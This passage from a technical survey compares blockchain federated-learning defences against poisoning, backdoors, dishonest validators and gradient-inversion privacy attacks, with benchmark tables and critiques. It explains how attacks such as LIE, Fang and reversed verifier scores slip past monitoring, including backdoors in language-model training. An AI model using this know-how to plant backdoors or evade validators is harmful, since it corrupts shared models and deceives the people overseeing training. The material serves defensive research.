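- **Fang.** The attacker runs its own copy of an aggregation rule and searches for a harmful update that gets past it.

LIE shows why an update's distance from the average is a poor test for poisoning. An honest update typically differs from the average by about one standard deviation in each parameter. In the example, the poisoned updates differ by only half a standard deviation, so they lie closer to the average than most honest updates do.

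In the study, attackers using the three informed attacks could see every honest update from the current round. A real attacker would know less, because PoCQ's participants commit to their updates before revealing any. But colluding validators could pool the updates they received in the previous round, which might be enough for a rough version of LIE.

### What the benchmark found

Abed and colleagues simulated 20 nodes, four of them malicious, for 50 rounds. The nodes trained a small network on PathMNIST, a set of colon tissue images in nine classes. In one setting, every node had a similar mix of classes. In the other, the split was random and unequal, so a node could have many images of some tissues and almost none of others. Abed and colleagues designed PoCQ and also ran all the systems they compared it with, so no neutral party chose the settings.

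VBFL and LBFL rejected almost all honest updates on uneven data under their published settings, so Abed and colleagues made one concession and loosened both to the most permissive setting at which training still progressed. Each cell in the table gives the share of poisoned updates, then the share of honest ones, that a system kept out of the model on uneven data. Both shares include updates from nodes the system had suspended or blacklisted.

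| Attack | PoCQ | VBFL | LBFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | –, 0.5% | –, 10% | –, 81% |
| Noise | 93%, 0.3% | 51%, 5% | 92%, 77% |
| Sign flipping | 91%, 0% | 69%, 8% | 92%, 79% |
| LIE | 0%, 0.1% | 0%, 8% | 8%, 73% |
| Min-Max | 5%, 0.7% | 25%, 8% | 96%, 78% |
| Fang | 7.5%, 5% | 0%, 10% | 0%, 76% |
| Average of the five attacks | 39%, 1% | 29%, 8% | 58%, 77% |

PoCQ caught nearly all the noise and sign-flipping attacks. The size test caught the noise and the direction test caught the sign flipping, so both were needed. PoCQ missed nearly all the informed attacks, including every LIE update. The LIE updates looked more typical than honest ones, with an average cosine similarity to the median direction of 0.69, compared with 0.23 for honest updates in the same runs.

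Other systems that treat similarity as a sign of honesty face the same problem. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026), for example, uses cosine similarity as its main signal, although it lists LIE and Min-Max among the attacks designed to pass common defences.

LBFL rejected the most poisoned updates only because it rejected most updates of any kind. Under the Fang attack, it rejected three-quarters of the honest updates and none of the poisoned ones.

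The systems also excluded different participants at some point during the run. The five attacks involved 20 malicious nodes and 80 honest ones, counting each node once per attack.

| System | Malicious nodes excluded | Honest nodes excluded | Exclusions that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoCQ | 8 of 20 | 4 of 80 | 67% |
| VBFL | 12 of 20 | 25 of 80 | 32% |
| LBFL | 12 of 20 | 42 of 80 | 22% |

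Picking nodes at random would be correct 20% of the time, so LBFL's exclusions were little different from random selection. PoCQ caught fewer attackers, and the eight it caught were probably the four that added noise and the four that flipped signs. Its exclusions were temporary, and none occurred after round 18.

With similar data at every node, PoCQ rejected 41% of poisoned updates and 0.2% of honest ones on average. VBFL rejected 34% of poisoned updates and 36% of honest ones, and LBFL rejected 62% and 46%. VBFL caught none of the updates poisoned with noise in this setting, although it caught half of them on uneven data. Abed and colleagues explain that VBFL's validators retrain each candidate model before testing it, and that one epoch on representative images repairs the damage from the noise.

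This doesn't match VBFL's published design, in which validators train only the benchmark. But elsewhere Abed and colleagues describe a comparison with a benchmark, so it is unclear which test they ran. If they retrained every candidate, their VBFL results are for a different and slower system.

### Why final accuracy differs so little

The next table shows each model's accuracy on PathMNIST, averaged over the last ten rounds. The averages cover the five attacks and a run without one.

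| System | Uneven data, no attack | Uneven data, sign flipping | Uneven data, average | Similar data, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 77.6% | 67.9% | 74.9% | 77.4% |
| Krum | 45.5% | 42.5% | 46.0% | 67.1% |
| Trimmed mean | 76.9% | 67.7% | 74.0% | 78.0% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 76.2% | 68.2% | 72.5% | 77.2% |
| PoCQ | 77.6% | 77.2% | 76.8% | 78.2% |
| VBFL | 76.9% | 75.7% | 76.1% | 78.0% |
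| LBFL | 71.0% | 70.0% | 71.0% | 77.7% |

PoCQ had the highest average accuracy, but it beat VBFL by only 0.7 points on uneven data and 0.1 on similar data. It beat plain averaging, which has no defence, by 1.9 points on uneven data. Without the sign-flipping attack, that lead shrinks to 0.4 points, and plain averaging did slightly better than PoCQ under the LIE and Fang attacks. Four attackers using the subtler methods did little damage to a network of 20, so accuracy hardly shows whether a defence detected them.

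Krum did badly even when nobody attacked, because it uses only one node's update per round and no node had a representative mix of tissues. The study gave Krum and the trimmed mean the exact number of attackers, so a wrong estimate of that number doesn't explain the result.

Another experiment casts doubt on the small differences in accuracy. Abed and colleagues found that PoCQ's detection rate rose from 13% to 93% when they doubled the strength of the noise from 0.002 to 0.004. They argue that noise too weak to detect is also too weak to matter. Yet PoCQ's accuracy was 74.7% with the weakest noise (0.0005), almost three points below its result without an attack, and 77.2% with the strongest (0.008).

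Either undetected noise does some harm, or accuracy varies by up to three points from one run to the next. The counts of excluded nodes imply one run per attack, so it is unclear which explanation is right. If the variation is that large, PoCQ's lead over VBFL may be chance. The gap in excluded honest nodes is much too large to dismiss as chance, though it also comes from a single dataset and one level of unevenness. *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (2026), a survey, recommends varying the unevenness, the number of attackers and how often they take part, since each affects whether a defence works.

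It is easier to show that PoCQ validates updates quickly. Each validator spent 125 milliseconds per round on validation, compared with 253 for LBFL and 1,530 for VBFL. PoCQ spends more time on signatures, so its total overhead of 296 milliseconds was only slightly below LBFL's 308. Training took about 3.6 seconds per round in all three systems. A larger model would widen the gap in validation time, because comparing two updates takes far less computation than training on either.

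### When attackers near half the network

Abed and colleagues raised the number of malicious nodes from 4 to 11 out of 20 to find where PoCQ fails. Even with 11 attackers, PoCQ rejected nearly all the noisy updates, and accuracy fell only from 77.2% to 73.1%. Each attacker's noise is different, so the attackers' updates don't share a false direction, and each update remains suspiciously large.

Sign flipping makes all the attackers push the model in the same direction. With 8 attackers, PoCQ still reached 77.6% accuracy, although it wrongly rejected 11% of honest updates. With 10 attackers, it rejected 96% of honest updates and its accuracy fell to 13.2%, while VBFL fell to 18.6% and LBFL to 4.7%. Random guessing among the nine classes gets about 11%.

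Small comparison groups explain part of this. Suppose a validator receives five updates and judges each against the other four plus its own. If the validator and the worker are both honest, attackers need three of the other four places in the comparison group to control the median. With random assignment, this happens 2% of the time when 4 of 20 nodes are attackers, 21% when 8 are and 38% when 10 are. The panel's vote corrects some of these errors, but every honest node that PoCQ suspends raises the attackers' share of the remaining nodes. Larger panels did not help in the study because their members come from the same population.

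Abed and colleagues conclude that PoCQ works as long as attackers make up less than half of the network. The evidence supports this only for noise and sign flipping, the two attacks in the stress test. The informed attacks, which PoCQ mostly misses, were tested alone only with four attackers among 20 participants. Another experiment, which combined four Fang attackers with six validators that voted dishonestly, suggests what informed attacks can do in larger proportions. After PoCQ removed the six validators and suspended four honest nodes, the Fang attackers made up four of the ten active participants, and accuracy fell to 67.7%.

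### What these error rates mean for deposits

Under the deposit inequality, no deposit makes honest work pay if $f$ (the share of honest updates rejected) and $p$ (the share of bad updates accepted) add up to 1 or more. In the benchmark, $f + p$ is about 1.19 (0.765 + 0.424) for LBFL on uneven data and about 1.01 (0.357 + 0.657) for VBFL on similar data. In both cases, validators rejected honest updates at a higher rate than poisoned ones, so a deposit would punish honest participants more than attackers.

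On uneven data, PoCQ rejects 1.1% of honest updates and accepts 60.7% of poisoned ones, so its two error rates sum to 0.62. If training costs 6 tokens and an accepted update earns 10, a deposit of just under 6 tokens would be enough. But those rates are averages over different attacks. Against LIE alone, PoCQ accepts every poisoned update and rejects 0.1% of honest ones, so the sum is 1.001 and no deposit works there either.

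These figures are only an illustration. The inequality assumes that attackers save the cost of training, but the attackers in the benchmark trained before corrupting their updates. The benchmark's rejection rates also include updates that a system blocked because it had already excluded the sender.

### Backdoors

Accuracy on ordinary data is a poor test for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model for chosen inputs. When García-Márquez and colleagues put an attacker in every pool of Proof of Federated Learning, the final model classified ordinary handwritten digits with 98% accuracy. It also scored 98% on the attacker's task, compared with 72% to 80% for the systems that resisted the attack.

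FLock's designers tested their stake-weighted validators against a backdoor attack over 200 rounds of language-model training. *Scaling Decentralized Learning with FLock* (2025) reports that the attack succeeded almost 0% of the time, compared with about 90% for three ordinary federated learning algorithms. None of the three had any defence against poisoning, so the comparison doesn't show whether voting by stake works better than a defence such as Krum on a central server.

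*FedBlock* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) treats similarity between updates as a reason for suspicion, whereas Krum and PoCQ treat it as a sign of trustworthiness. Attackers who plant the same backdoor train towards the same false goal, so their updates should resemble one another, while honest updates from uneven data vary.

FedBlock's validators, called verifiers, examine only the last layer of the model, where each output corresponds to one class. They run two checks on the updates. The first flags the half of the updates that most closely follow the average change. The second splits the updates into two groups by how each class's outputs changed, and flags the group that contains the client with the worst record. An update scores 0 if both checks flag it, ½ if only one does and 1 if neither does. A smart contract averages each client's scores over time into a trust score, then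 weights the client's updates by trust and data size.

In FedBlock's main tests, a quarter of the clients were malicious and planted backdoors in rare kinds of images, which honest participants' data hardly cover. Over 500 rounds, FedBlock identified essentially all the malicious updates, and the backdoors worked on only 1% to 4% of the attackers' images for CIFAR-10 and 6% to 8% for handwritten characters. However, it correctly recognised only 74% to 84% of honest updates. Some errors are inevitable because the checks flag about half of the updates and one of the two groups even when nobody is attacking.

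Nguyen and colleagues then made some verifiers dishonest. These verifiers reversed their scores, giving 1 to updates they believed malicious and 0 to those they believed honest.

| Verifiers that reverse their scores | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2% | 1% |
| 10% | 83.9% | 58% |
| 20% | 84.6% | 73% |
| 30% | 83.8% | 77% |

When 20% of verifiers were dishonest, the backdoor worked almost three-quarters of the time, yet ordinary accuracy was slightly higher than with no dishonest verifiers. Monitoring only the model's accuracy would not have revealed the backdoor.

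A few dishonest verifiers did a lot of damage. FedBlock averages the scores instead of taking a median, and each client gets only about 3.5 scores per round. The second check probably adds to the damage, because it uses the lowest trust score to decide which group is malicious. If a false rating gives an honest client that score, honest verifiers will flag the wrong group too.

Nguyen and colleagues tested a remedy that accepts only clients with a trust score above ½ as verifiers. This brought backdoor success on CIFAR-10 back down to between 0.5% and 7%, depending on the attack. The rule works when dishonest verifiers also send poisoned updates, because those updates lower their trust scores. Like BFLC's elections, it wouldn't stop an account that trains honestly and lies only when it judges others.

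FedBlock's trust score also changes slowly because it weights old and new behaviour equally. A client that earns 100 perfect scores and then receives ten zeros still has a trust score of 0.91. Its backdoored updates would enter the shared model at 91% of full weight, and it could keep scoring other clients' updates.

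## How can others check that validators and aggregators did their job?

A ledger would accept the reversed scores that verifiers submitted in FedBlock's tests. Other cheating by the people who judge, combine or pay for updates looks just as normal on the ledger.

| Dishonest act | What the ledger shows | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Bad-mouthing an honest update | A validly signed vote | The measurements behind the vote |
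| Voting without checking | A vote that looks like any other | Repeating the check |
| Altering the combined model | A new model with a valid signature | Redoing the average, or a proof that it is right |
| Copying another participant's update | Two updates from two accounts | The order of submission, or a proof of training |
| Withholding or changing rewards | A different payment, or none | The payment that the aggregator promised earlier |

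Designers have tried three ways to make this work checkable. Validators can publish the evidence behind a vote so that anyone can recompute it. A network can accept results immediately and recalculate them only if someone objects. Whoever did a calculation can also attach a mathematical proof that it is correct.

### Votes with their evidence attached

A vote in VBFL depends on training that the validator does on its own data, so other nodes can't tell a false vote from an honest one. PoCQ tests the size and direction of updates, and Abed and colleagues designed it so that other nodes can repeat most of the work.

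Any node can repeat the calculation that assigns validators from the previous block's hash, so a validator can't deny that it was assigned to judge a particular update. After training, the worker signs and publishes a hash of its update and the lengths of the changes in the model's four weight matrices. The worker sends the update to its validators only after the block containing these commitments has closed, and the validators check it against the hash and the lengths. This commit-then-reveal order, which the platform-free version of Proof of Federated Learning also uses, stops a participant from copying another's update or tailoring a poisoned update to the honest ones from the same round.

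Each validator publishes its vote with the four size ratios and the cosine similarity that led to it. Suppose a worker's first matrix changed by 1.3, and the validator's comparison group changed by 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.5. The median is 1.2, so the ratio is about 1.08. If the validator publishes a ratio of 3, any node can show it is false, because all six values are public.

Only nodes that hold the updates can calculate the cosine similarity, so a worker whose update was rejected can challenge the vote. The validator must then reveal its own update and the others in its comparison group, and any node can check them against their hashes and recalculate the result. A validator that doesn't respond loses the challenge. A worker that challenges a correct vote loses reputation.

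PoCQ permanently removes a node only for breaches that the records prove:

- its update doesn't match the hash it published,
- its update doesn't match the lengths it published,
- it reuses a hash from one of its own earlier updates,
- it submits a hash that another node published first, or
- its vote contradicts its own published measurements.

An honest clinic with unusual patients may also have its updates rejected, so a rejection only lowers the sender's reputation, and repeated rejections lead to a temporary suspension. As with BFLC's blacklist, an expelled attacker can return under a new name unless the network controls its membership.

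### What PoCQ catches and misses

Abed and colleagues tested these rules with 20 nodes on unevenly distributed tissue images. Without an attack, the model reached 77.6% accuracy.

| Behaviour | Cheats | Cheats caught | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting against every update | 3, 6 or 9 | All | 76.7%, 76.8%, 75.8% |
| Resubmitting one's own old update | 4 | 4 | 77.2% |
| Submitting another node's update | 4 | 4 | 77.7% |
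| Resubmitting one's own old update, slightly altered | 4 | 2 | 74.9% |
| Submitting another node's update, slightly altered | 4 | 0 | 77.2% |

PoCQ expelled all the bad-mouthing validators, even when they made up 45% of the network, and no honest nodes. This doesn't require a majority of honest voters, because each validator's vote can be checked against its own signed measurements. But the test was easy because the validators' votes contradicted their measurements in every case, so none had falsified the measurements to match. A more careful validator could publish a cosine similarity of −0.5, well below PoCQ's limit of −0.1, and its false vote would look consistent until the worker challenged it.

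False approvals are harder to expose because only a rejected worker can challenge a vote, and only a vote on its own update. Nobody can challenge a validator that invents a good cosine similarity for an accomplice. A lazy validator can also avoid challenges by calculating the size ratios from the public lengths, making up a cosine similarity of 0.2 and approving every update.

The leader who wrote the previous block can probably influence which validators audit it, although Abed and colleagues say that no node can do this. The block includes a timestamp, and changing it slightly gives a different hash and therefore a different assignment. With four attackers among 20 nodes and five validators per worker, a given attacker has all three of its accomplices on its panel about 1% of the time. A malicious leader would need about a hundred tries to arrange this, which takes a computer almost no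 time. The three could then approve a sign-flipped update, which only the direction test can detect.

Someone could also use the copying rule against an honest worker. PoCQ's hash covers the update but not the sender's identity, so anyone who sees the worker's hash before it reaches the ledger could publish it first and make the worker look like the copier. Including the identity in the hash would prevent this, but an exact copy would then have a different hash from the original, so the lookup would not detect it.

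Slightly altered copies of updates passed every check, since any small change produces a new hash and a copy of a good update has a normal size and direction. Abed and colleagues point out that these copies did no measurable harm to the model. But in a system that pays for updates, the copier would collect money for work it didn't do. Under PoCQ's rules, a copier would need somebody to send it the update before the commitments close, so the most likely culprits are two colluding participants or one owner with two accounts.

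None of the five grounds for removal covers the leader's calculation of the new model. Workers send their updates only to their own validators, and the block contains no model parameters, so most nodes can't recompute the average.

### Accept first, dispute later

Checking everything wastes effort when nobody cheats. In an optimistic design, the network accepts a result as soon as somebody publishes it, and runs the computation-heavy check only if someone objects within a fixed period. PoCQ uses this approach for its direction test, and DICE uses it when validators disagree about a task.

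Someone then has to decide who is right. In PoCQ, any node can do this by repeating the calculation. DICE draws a committee, which attackers can take over. *ZK-HybridFL* (Taherpour and Wang, 2026) leaves the decision to a fixed group of trusted nodes called oracles, and cancels a disputed block if more than two-thirds of them reject it. This brings back a central authority, though it is made up of several nodes.

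Taherpour and Wang's design fines a node that wrongly disputes a valid block but not one that submits an invalid block, since the submitter may have made an honest mistake. A cheat therefore risks only the rejection of its block, while a node that reports it risks a fine if the oracles disagree with the report. A network that relies on objections should normally put the greater risk on the cheat.

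### SettleFL: making the aggregator pay

*SettleFL* (Liang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) applies both disputes and proofs to rewards. It assumes a single aggregator that calculates what each participant earned in each round and may try to cheat. The aggregator might promise participants one set of rewards and record another, refuse to record any, or record them and never send the money. Participants may also cheat by disputing out-of-date records. The design does not cover collusion between the aggregator and a participant, or how the aggregator measures contributions.

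The aggregator locks up the reward money in a smart contract at the start. After each round, it adds a row to a table of rewards and publishes a commitment to the whole table:

$$C = H\big(H(V),\, H(P),\, \rho\big)$$

Here $H$ is a hash function, $V$ is the table, $P$ is the list of participants and $\rho$ is a random number that prevents outsiders from guessing the table's contents. The aggregator also sends the table and its signature to the participants, who check that the hash matches and that their own reward is correct. A participant who finds a problem can leave, having lost at most one round's pay. At the end, anyone can trigger the payment, so the aggregator can't withhold it.

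SettleFL has two ways to stop an aggregator from changing rewards that were already earned, such as cutting hospital A's 3 tokens from the first round to 0 when it publishes the table for the second. Both use SNARKs, which are zero-knowledge proofs that are very short and quick to check. They convince others that a calculation is correct without showing them the private inputs.

In the **Commit-and-Challenge** variant, the contract accepts each hash without checking it. If A notices the change, it submits a proof that it knows the signed table behind the first round's hash. The aggregator must then prove that the second table keeps the first one intact and only adds a row. Here it can't, so it loses the dispute and pays a penalty. An honest aggregator can answer a false challenge with the same kind of proof, and the challenger loses a deposit. Participants are paid only after the dispute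 period ends.

In the **Commit-with-Proof** variant, the aggregator attaches that proof to every new hash, and the contract rejects the hash if the proof fails. A's first reward is safe immediately.

Liang and colleagues ran both variants on a public Ethereum test network with 800 participants and 50 rounds. The table converts the fees to dollars at Ethereum's prices in February 2026.

| Step | Commit-and-Challenge | Commit-with-Proof |
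|---|---|---|
| Recording 50 rounds | $0.47 | $2.08 |
| One challenge and one response | $0.08 | Not needed |
| Paying 800 participants | $3.43 | $3.43 |
| Total, including set-up | $4.00 | $5.54 |

Proofs for every round therefore cost about $1.50 more in fees over the whole run, and most of the money in both variants is spent on the final payments. The proof took 2.2 seconds on a graphics card and 21 to 146 seconds on ordinary processors, depending on the software. With 200 rounds instead of 50, the proof no longer fit in the graphics card's memory.

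### Who is watching?

Commit-and-Challenge works only if somebody notices the fraud and objects in time. Liang and colleagues assume that participants are rational and argue that they will all check if the penalty a successful challenger collects exceeds the challenger's fee. In their example, the reward is 2 tokens, the penalty is 3 and the fee is 1, so a participant who checks gets 2 + 3 − 1 = 4 tokens, compared with 2 for one who doesn't.

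But the argument also assumes that the aggregator is honest. If it is, there is no penalty to collect, so a participant who checks gets the same 2 tokens as one who doesn't, and has spent effort on checking. If everyone stops checking for this reason, the aggregator can cheat without being caught. The formula for a cheating aggregator also leaves out the money it gains by underpaying participants. In the example, an honest aggregator earns 13 tokens and an undetected cheat earns 9 plus whatever it kept, so cheating pays if it keeps more than 4.

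The assumption that at least one participant checks is still reasonable for many networks, because checking takes only a hash and a signature and participants want to know what they earned. If 800 participants each independently have a 1% chance of checking, at least one checks 99.97% of the time. With 20 participants who each have a 10% chance, the figure is 88%. But participants' checks may not be independent. If they all use the same app and it skips the check, no one checks.

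Neither variant ensures fair rewards. The proof shows that the aggregator kept the old rows, but it would still be valid if the aggregator entered a zero for hospital A in the new row. Hospital A would have to notice and leave. An aggregator could also give most of the money to an accomplice each round, and SettleFL would enforce those payments.

### Proving that the combined model is right

*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* uses zero-knowledge proofs to check the aggregator's main job. Each client publishes a separate commitment to every parameter of its model, which fixes the values but hides them, and sends the values themselves to the aggregator. The aggregator then proves three things:

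- it correctly calculated each client's cosine similarity to the average,
- it counted the clients above a fixed threshold and no others, and
- the new model is the average of the clients it counted.

Anyone can check the proof, which must cover every signed submission that arrived before the deadline, so the aggregator can't drop one unnoticed. The proof also hides which clients the aggregator rejected, so attackers can't use it to learn how close they came to the threshold.

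Rules such as Krum and the median take a lot of computation to prove because they involve sorting or many comparisons, so the system uses a simple threshold. This choice reduced accuracy only slightly. Across three datasets and six attacks, the system lost an average of 2.7 percentage points of accuracy compared with training without an attack. An earlier system by the same group, whose rules are impractical to prove, lost 1.8 points, the median lost 2.8 and Krum lost 4.1.

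However, the proofs took minutes to produce and check in the tests and filled hundreds of megabytes. Their size grows with the number of parameters multiplied by the number of clients. The network in PoCQ's tests has about 1.66 million parameters, so if 20 clients each published a 29-byte commitment for every parameter, the commitments alone would take up nearly a gigabyte per round.

Clients can also test the aggregator without any attached proof. In *Repurposing Backdoors for Good* (2026), a client hides a backdoor in its update, then tests whether the combined model reacts to it. If the backdoor works at least 70% of the time, the client concludes that the aggregator included its update. Ordinary training erases the backdoor, so the client has to plant it again for the next check. A defence like FedBlock might expel the client for planting a backdoor.

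### Proving that the training happened

A zero-knowledge proof of training could catch the altered copies that PoCQ misses. *ZKBoost* (2026) defines it as a proof that the prover knows a dataset from which a prescribed algorithm produces the submitted model. Others learn nothing about the data or the model beyond the commitments to them. A free-rider that altered someone else's update would have no such dataset.

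Proofs of training take much more computing resources than proofs that a finished model gave a certain answer. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training takes a long time, is often partly random and involves orders of magnitude more computation. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) collects figures for four earlier systems: a 2023 proof by Garg and colleagues, Confidential-DPproof, ZKAudit and Kaizen. The table compares them with two newer systems that prove only how well a model performs.

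| System | Parameters | What the proof covers | Time to produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | About 1,000 | The whole training | 10 minutes, after an hour of preparation |
| Confidential-DPproof | 41,000 | The whole training, with a privacy guarantee | 100 hours |
| ZKAudit | 3.5 million | One training step | 5.5 minutes |
| Kaizen | 10.1 million | One training step | 14.7 minutes |
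| ZK-HybridFL | 1.3 million | The loss on ten test examples | 76 seconds on a graphics card, 11 minutes without |
| zkLLMPoT | 1.1 to 1.5 billion | The loss on 512 tokens of text | 41 to 59 seconds, after 2 to 3.5 minutes of preparation |
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion | The loss on 512 tokens of text | 131 seconds |

A participant who trains on 600 images for five epochs in batches of ten runs 300 training steps. At Kaizen's speed, proving that single round of training would take about three days. Others can check the proof in a fraction of a second.

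Training is easier to prove when it adjusts only a small part of a language model. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports a proving time of 16.8 seconds per training step on 2,048 tokens, so 10,000 steps would take about 47 hours if proved one after another. A laptop can check the proof for the whole run in 0.18 seconds.

zkLLMPoT avoids the cost by proving the result instead of the training. The trainer first commits to its finished model, then an auditor chooses the test text, and the trainer proves what loss the model gets on it. The times in the table are sums of separate measurements of the main operations, run on artificial numbers, so a complete proof may take longer.

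In Proof-of-Collaborative-Learning, a miner could answer the test questions with a good model and submit a poisoned one. A proof like zkLLMPoT's would fix this weakness, because the answers would have to come from the submitted model.

ZK-HybridFL also proves a model's loss, but each node picks its own ten test examples and commits to them at the same time as the model. A node could therefore choose examples that its poisoned model handles well and still produce a valid proof. Taherpour and Wang write that the proofs let only correctly trained updates influence the ledger, although the proofs do not cover training. In their simulations, the system kept 88% accuracy on handwritten digits with 30% of nodes malicious. Those nodes added noise to their updates but did not choose test examples to hide it.

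The proofs may also be too slow for the system's schedule. Rounds on the digit task took about eight seconds, and nodes keep training while they produce their proofs. The task's model is based on MobileNetV2, and the version of MobileNetV2 in the table takes 76 seconds to prove on a graphics card. At that speed, a node with one such card would fall further behind every round, but the system allows a delay of only two rounds by default.

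### Correct proofs of bad training

Suppose hospital A relabels all its images of tumours as healthy tissue. It commits to this dataset, trains exactly as the rules require and proves it. Every statement in the proof is true, but the update is poisoned. Abed and colleagues make the same objection to FedPoP, a 2025 system that uses cryptographic proofs to show that participants trained, because its proofs don't distinguish training on genuine data from training on corrupted data.

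A proof of training would not stop one owner with two accounts either, since both accounts can train on the same records and prove it. A proof that the aggregator applied its filter correctly does not show that the filter works. PoCQ's test accepted every LIE update, so an aggregator using the same test could include those updates and still prove that it had applied the test correctly.

Proofs could also cover where the data came from. If a hospital's scanner signed each image, for example, a participant could prove that it had trained on real scans. But this would not expose A, whose scans are real but wrongly labeled. Only someone who can judge the images would notice the wrong labels.

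## What do these designs reveal and cost, and when is a blockchain worth having?

Most of the checks in these designs require someone to see a participant's update. A hospital that joins to keep its records private therefore needs to know how much an update reveals, and to whom.

### How an update leaks data

A neuron in the first layer of a network multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, plus a constant called the bias. Training adjusts these numbers according to the gradient, which measures how the model's loss $L$ changes with each of them. For a single record with inputs $x_i$, the gradients are

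$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = \delta\, x_i, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = \delta$$

where $w_i$ are the weights, $b$ is the bias and $\delta$ is an error term that is the same in both formulas. Suppose a hospital trains on one patient, aged 70 with a blood pressure of 140, and $\delta$ is 0.02. The gradients are 1.4, 2.8 and 0.02. Anyone who divides the first two by the third gets 70 and 140.

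With several patients, each gradient is a sum over all of them, and the division gives only a blend. Attackers can get around this by starting from random records and adjusting them until they would produce the observed gradient, or by solving for the records directly. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) solves for them directly, using a method from the codes that recover lost data packets. This method finds a sum with only one unknown, solves it, subtracts the answer from the other sums and repeats. The attacker only observes an honestly trained network, yet recovers 94% to 100% of the images in batches of up to 128. Earlier single-round attacks recovered about half of a batch of 100, even when the attacker controlled the network's parameters.

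By contrast, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, tested the first kind of attack on image classifiers and object detectors and found reconstruction improbable in modern configurations, even when the batch held a single image. The two results are compatible because they concern different attacks. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi also assume that a participant sends the gradient of one batch, whereas federated averaging usually sends the result of many training steps, which makes the data harder to reconstruct. But the range of attacks keeps growing. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) lists some that accumulate leakage over many rounds and some that recover text from language models.

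### What a shared, permanent record adds

In ordinary federated learning, only the server sees individual updates. BlockFL puts all of them in a block that every device downloads. PoCQ keeps updates out of its blocks, but four to six validators still see each one. If 20% of the members of a large network are curious about other people's data, a random panel of five includes at least one of them 67% of the time. Over ten rounds, at least one of them will almost certainly see an update from any given worker.

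Permanence makes this worse because an attacker can wait for better methods. An update that withstood every attack in 2025 is still on the ledger in 2026, along with the same participant's updates from every other round.

It also conflicts with European data protection law. The blockchain guidelines that the EU's data protection board adopted in July (EDPB, 2026) require organisations to limit how much personal data they process and how long they keep it, and to let people have it corrected or erased. Storing only a hash on the chain does not fully solve the problem, because a hash of personal data still counts as personal data, according to PPC Land's *edpb forces blockchain firms to avoid storing personal data on chain* (2026). A hospital could add a secret random number to a file before hashing it and later destroy both, which should leave a hash that nobody can link to a patient.

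### Scoring updates while hiding them

Secure aggregation lets a group add up updates without seeing any of them. One common method is Shamir's secret sharing. Suppose hospital A's update is 6 and hospital B's is 2. A picks a random line that starts at 6, such as $6 + 5x$, and sends its values at $x = 1, 2, 3$ (11, 16 and 21) to three aggregators, one each. Any two of them could together recover the 6, but one value alone is consistent with any starting point. B does the same with $2 + 3x$ and sends out 5, 8 and 11. Each aggregator adds its two numbers, which gives 16, 24 and 32. These lie on the line $8 + 8x$, which starts at the total, 8, and no single aggregator has learned either update.

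But this also hides cheating. If A sends 600 instead of 6, the total is 602 and the aggregators can't tell who was responsible. Krum, Shapley values, and PoCQ's size and direction tests all need the separate updates.

### Biscotti's attempt at both

*Biscotti* was the main early attempt to check updates and hide them in one system. Its stake is earned. In the default setup, 100 participants start with 10 units each and gain 5 for contributing to a block. A trusted authority hands out the first block, which contains the starting model, everyone's public keys and commitments to random noise that each participant has prepared for every future round. The authority has no role after that. A round then runs as follows:

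1. The hash of the last block picks three verifiers and three aggregators, with chances proportional to stake. They don't train in that round.
2. Each of the other participants trains, then uses a verifiable random function to find out which two participants must supply its noise.
3. It adds their noise to its update and sends the masked result to the verifiers, with commitments to the true update and the noise.
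4. The verifiers check that the commitments match, then run Multi-Krum, a version of Krum that accepts several updates instead of one. Out of 70 masked updates, they accept the 37 that lie closest to their neighbours, and sign the commitments.
5. A participant with signatures from most of the verifiers splits its *unmasked* update into secret shares for the aggregators, who add up the accepted updates and put only the total in the block.

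Since the noise hides updates only during the check, it doesn't reduce the model's accuracy. The commitments work because they can be combined without opening them:

$$\text{Comm}(\Delta + \zeta) = \text{Comm}(\Delta) \cdot \text{Comm}(\zeta)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the update and $\zeta$ is the noise. Without this check, an attacker could add noise of −9.7 to a poisoned update of +10 so that it looks like an honest +0.3, and the aggregators would add the full +10. Committing to the noise in advance and drawing its suppliers at random stops attackers from choosing noise that disguises a poisoned update.

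Privacy fails if all of a participant's noise suppliers collude with a verifier, because they can subtract the noise. If colluders hold 30% of the stake, two suppliers are both colluders 9% of the time. Biscotti therefore uses five suppliers in its larger test and calls the remaining risk negligible. All five are colluders about 0.24% of the time, but over 100 rounds a particular participant still has a 22% chance of being exposed at least once.

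Biscotti withstood a poisoning attack in which 30% of participants relabelled every handwritten 1 as a 7, and it tolerated up to 35% attackers. Training was slower at first because three verifiers drawn from this network have a malicious majority 22% of the time. This problem gradually went away as the honest participants' share of the stake rose from 70% to 87% during the run. With 200 participants and committees of 26, the model needed no more rounds than ordinary federated learning without an attack.

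The system took 266.7 minutes to run 100 rounds on 20 rented machines in six regions, compared with 20.8 minutes for ordinary federated learning. The model had only 7,850 parameters, and the system failed on models with more than 117,540. In the tests, all participants had similar data, and the attackers used neither backdoors nor updates adapted to the defence. The designers acknowledge that Multi-Krum could reject honest participants with unusual data, that the totals in the blocks can leak information, and that a participant could build up stake honestly before attacking.

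### The FLock protocol

A newer protocol, *FLock* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024), never unmasks an update, even to check it. It is a different system from the FLock token network that employs Lui and Sun. Each client keeps only the sign of each change and splits the signs into secret shares for a group of aggregators. For example, +0.3 and +10 both become +1. Working only on the shares, the aggregators find the majority sign for each parameter, then count how many of a client's signs differ from the majority. A client's score is a fixed limit minus this count, or zero if the count reaches the limit. With a limit of 5, a client that differs on 2 parameters scores 3, and one that differs on 6 scores 0. The new update is the average of the clients' signs, weighted by these scores.

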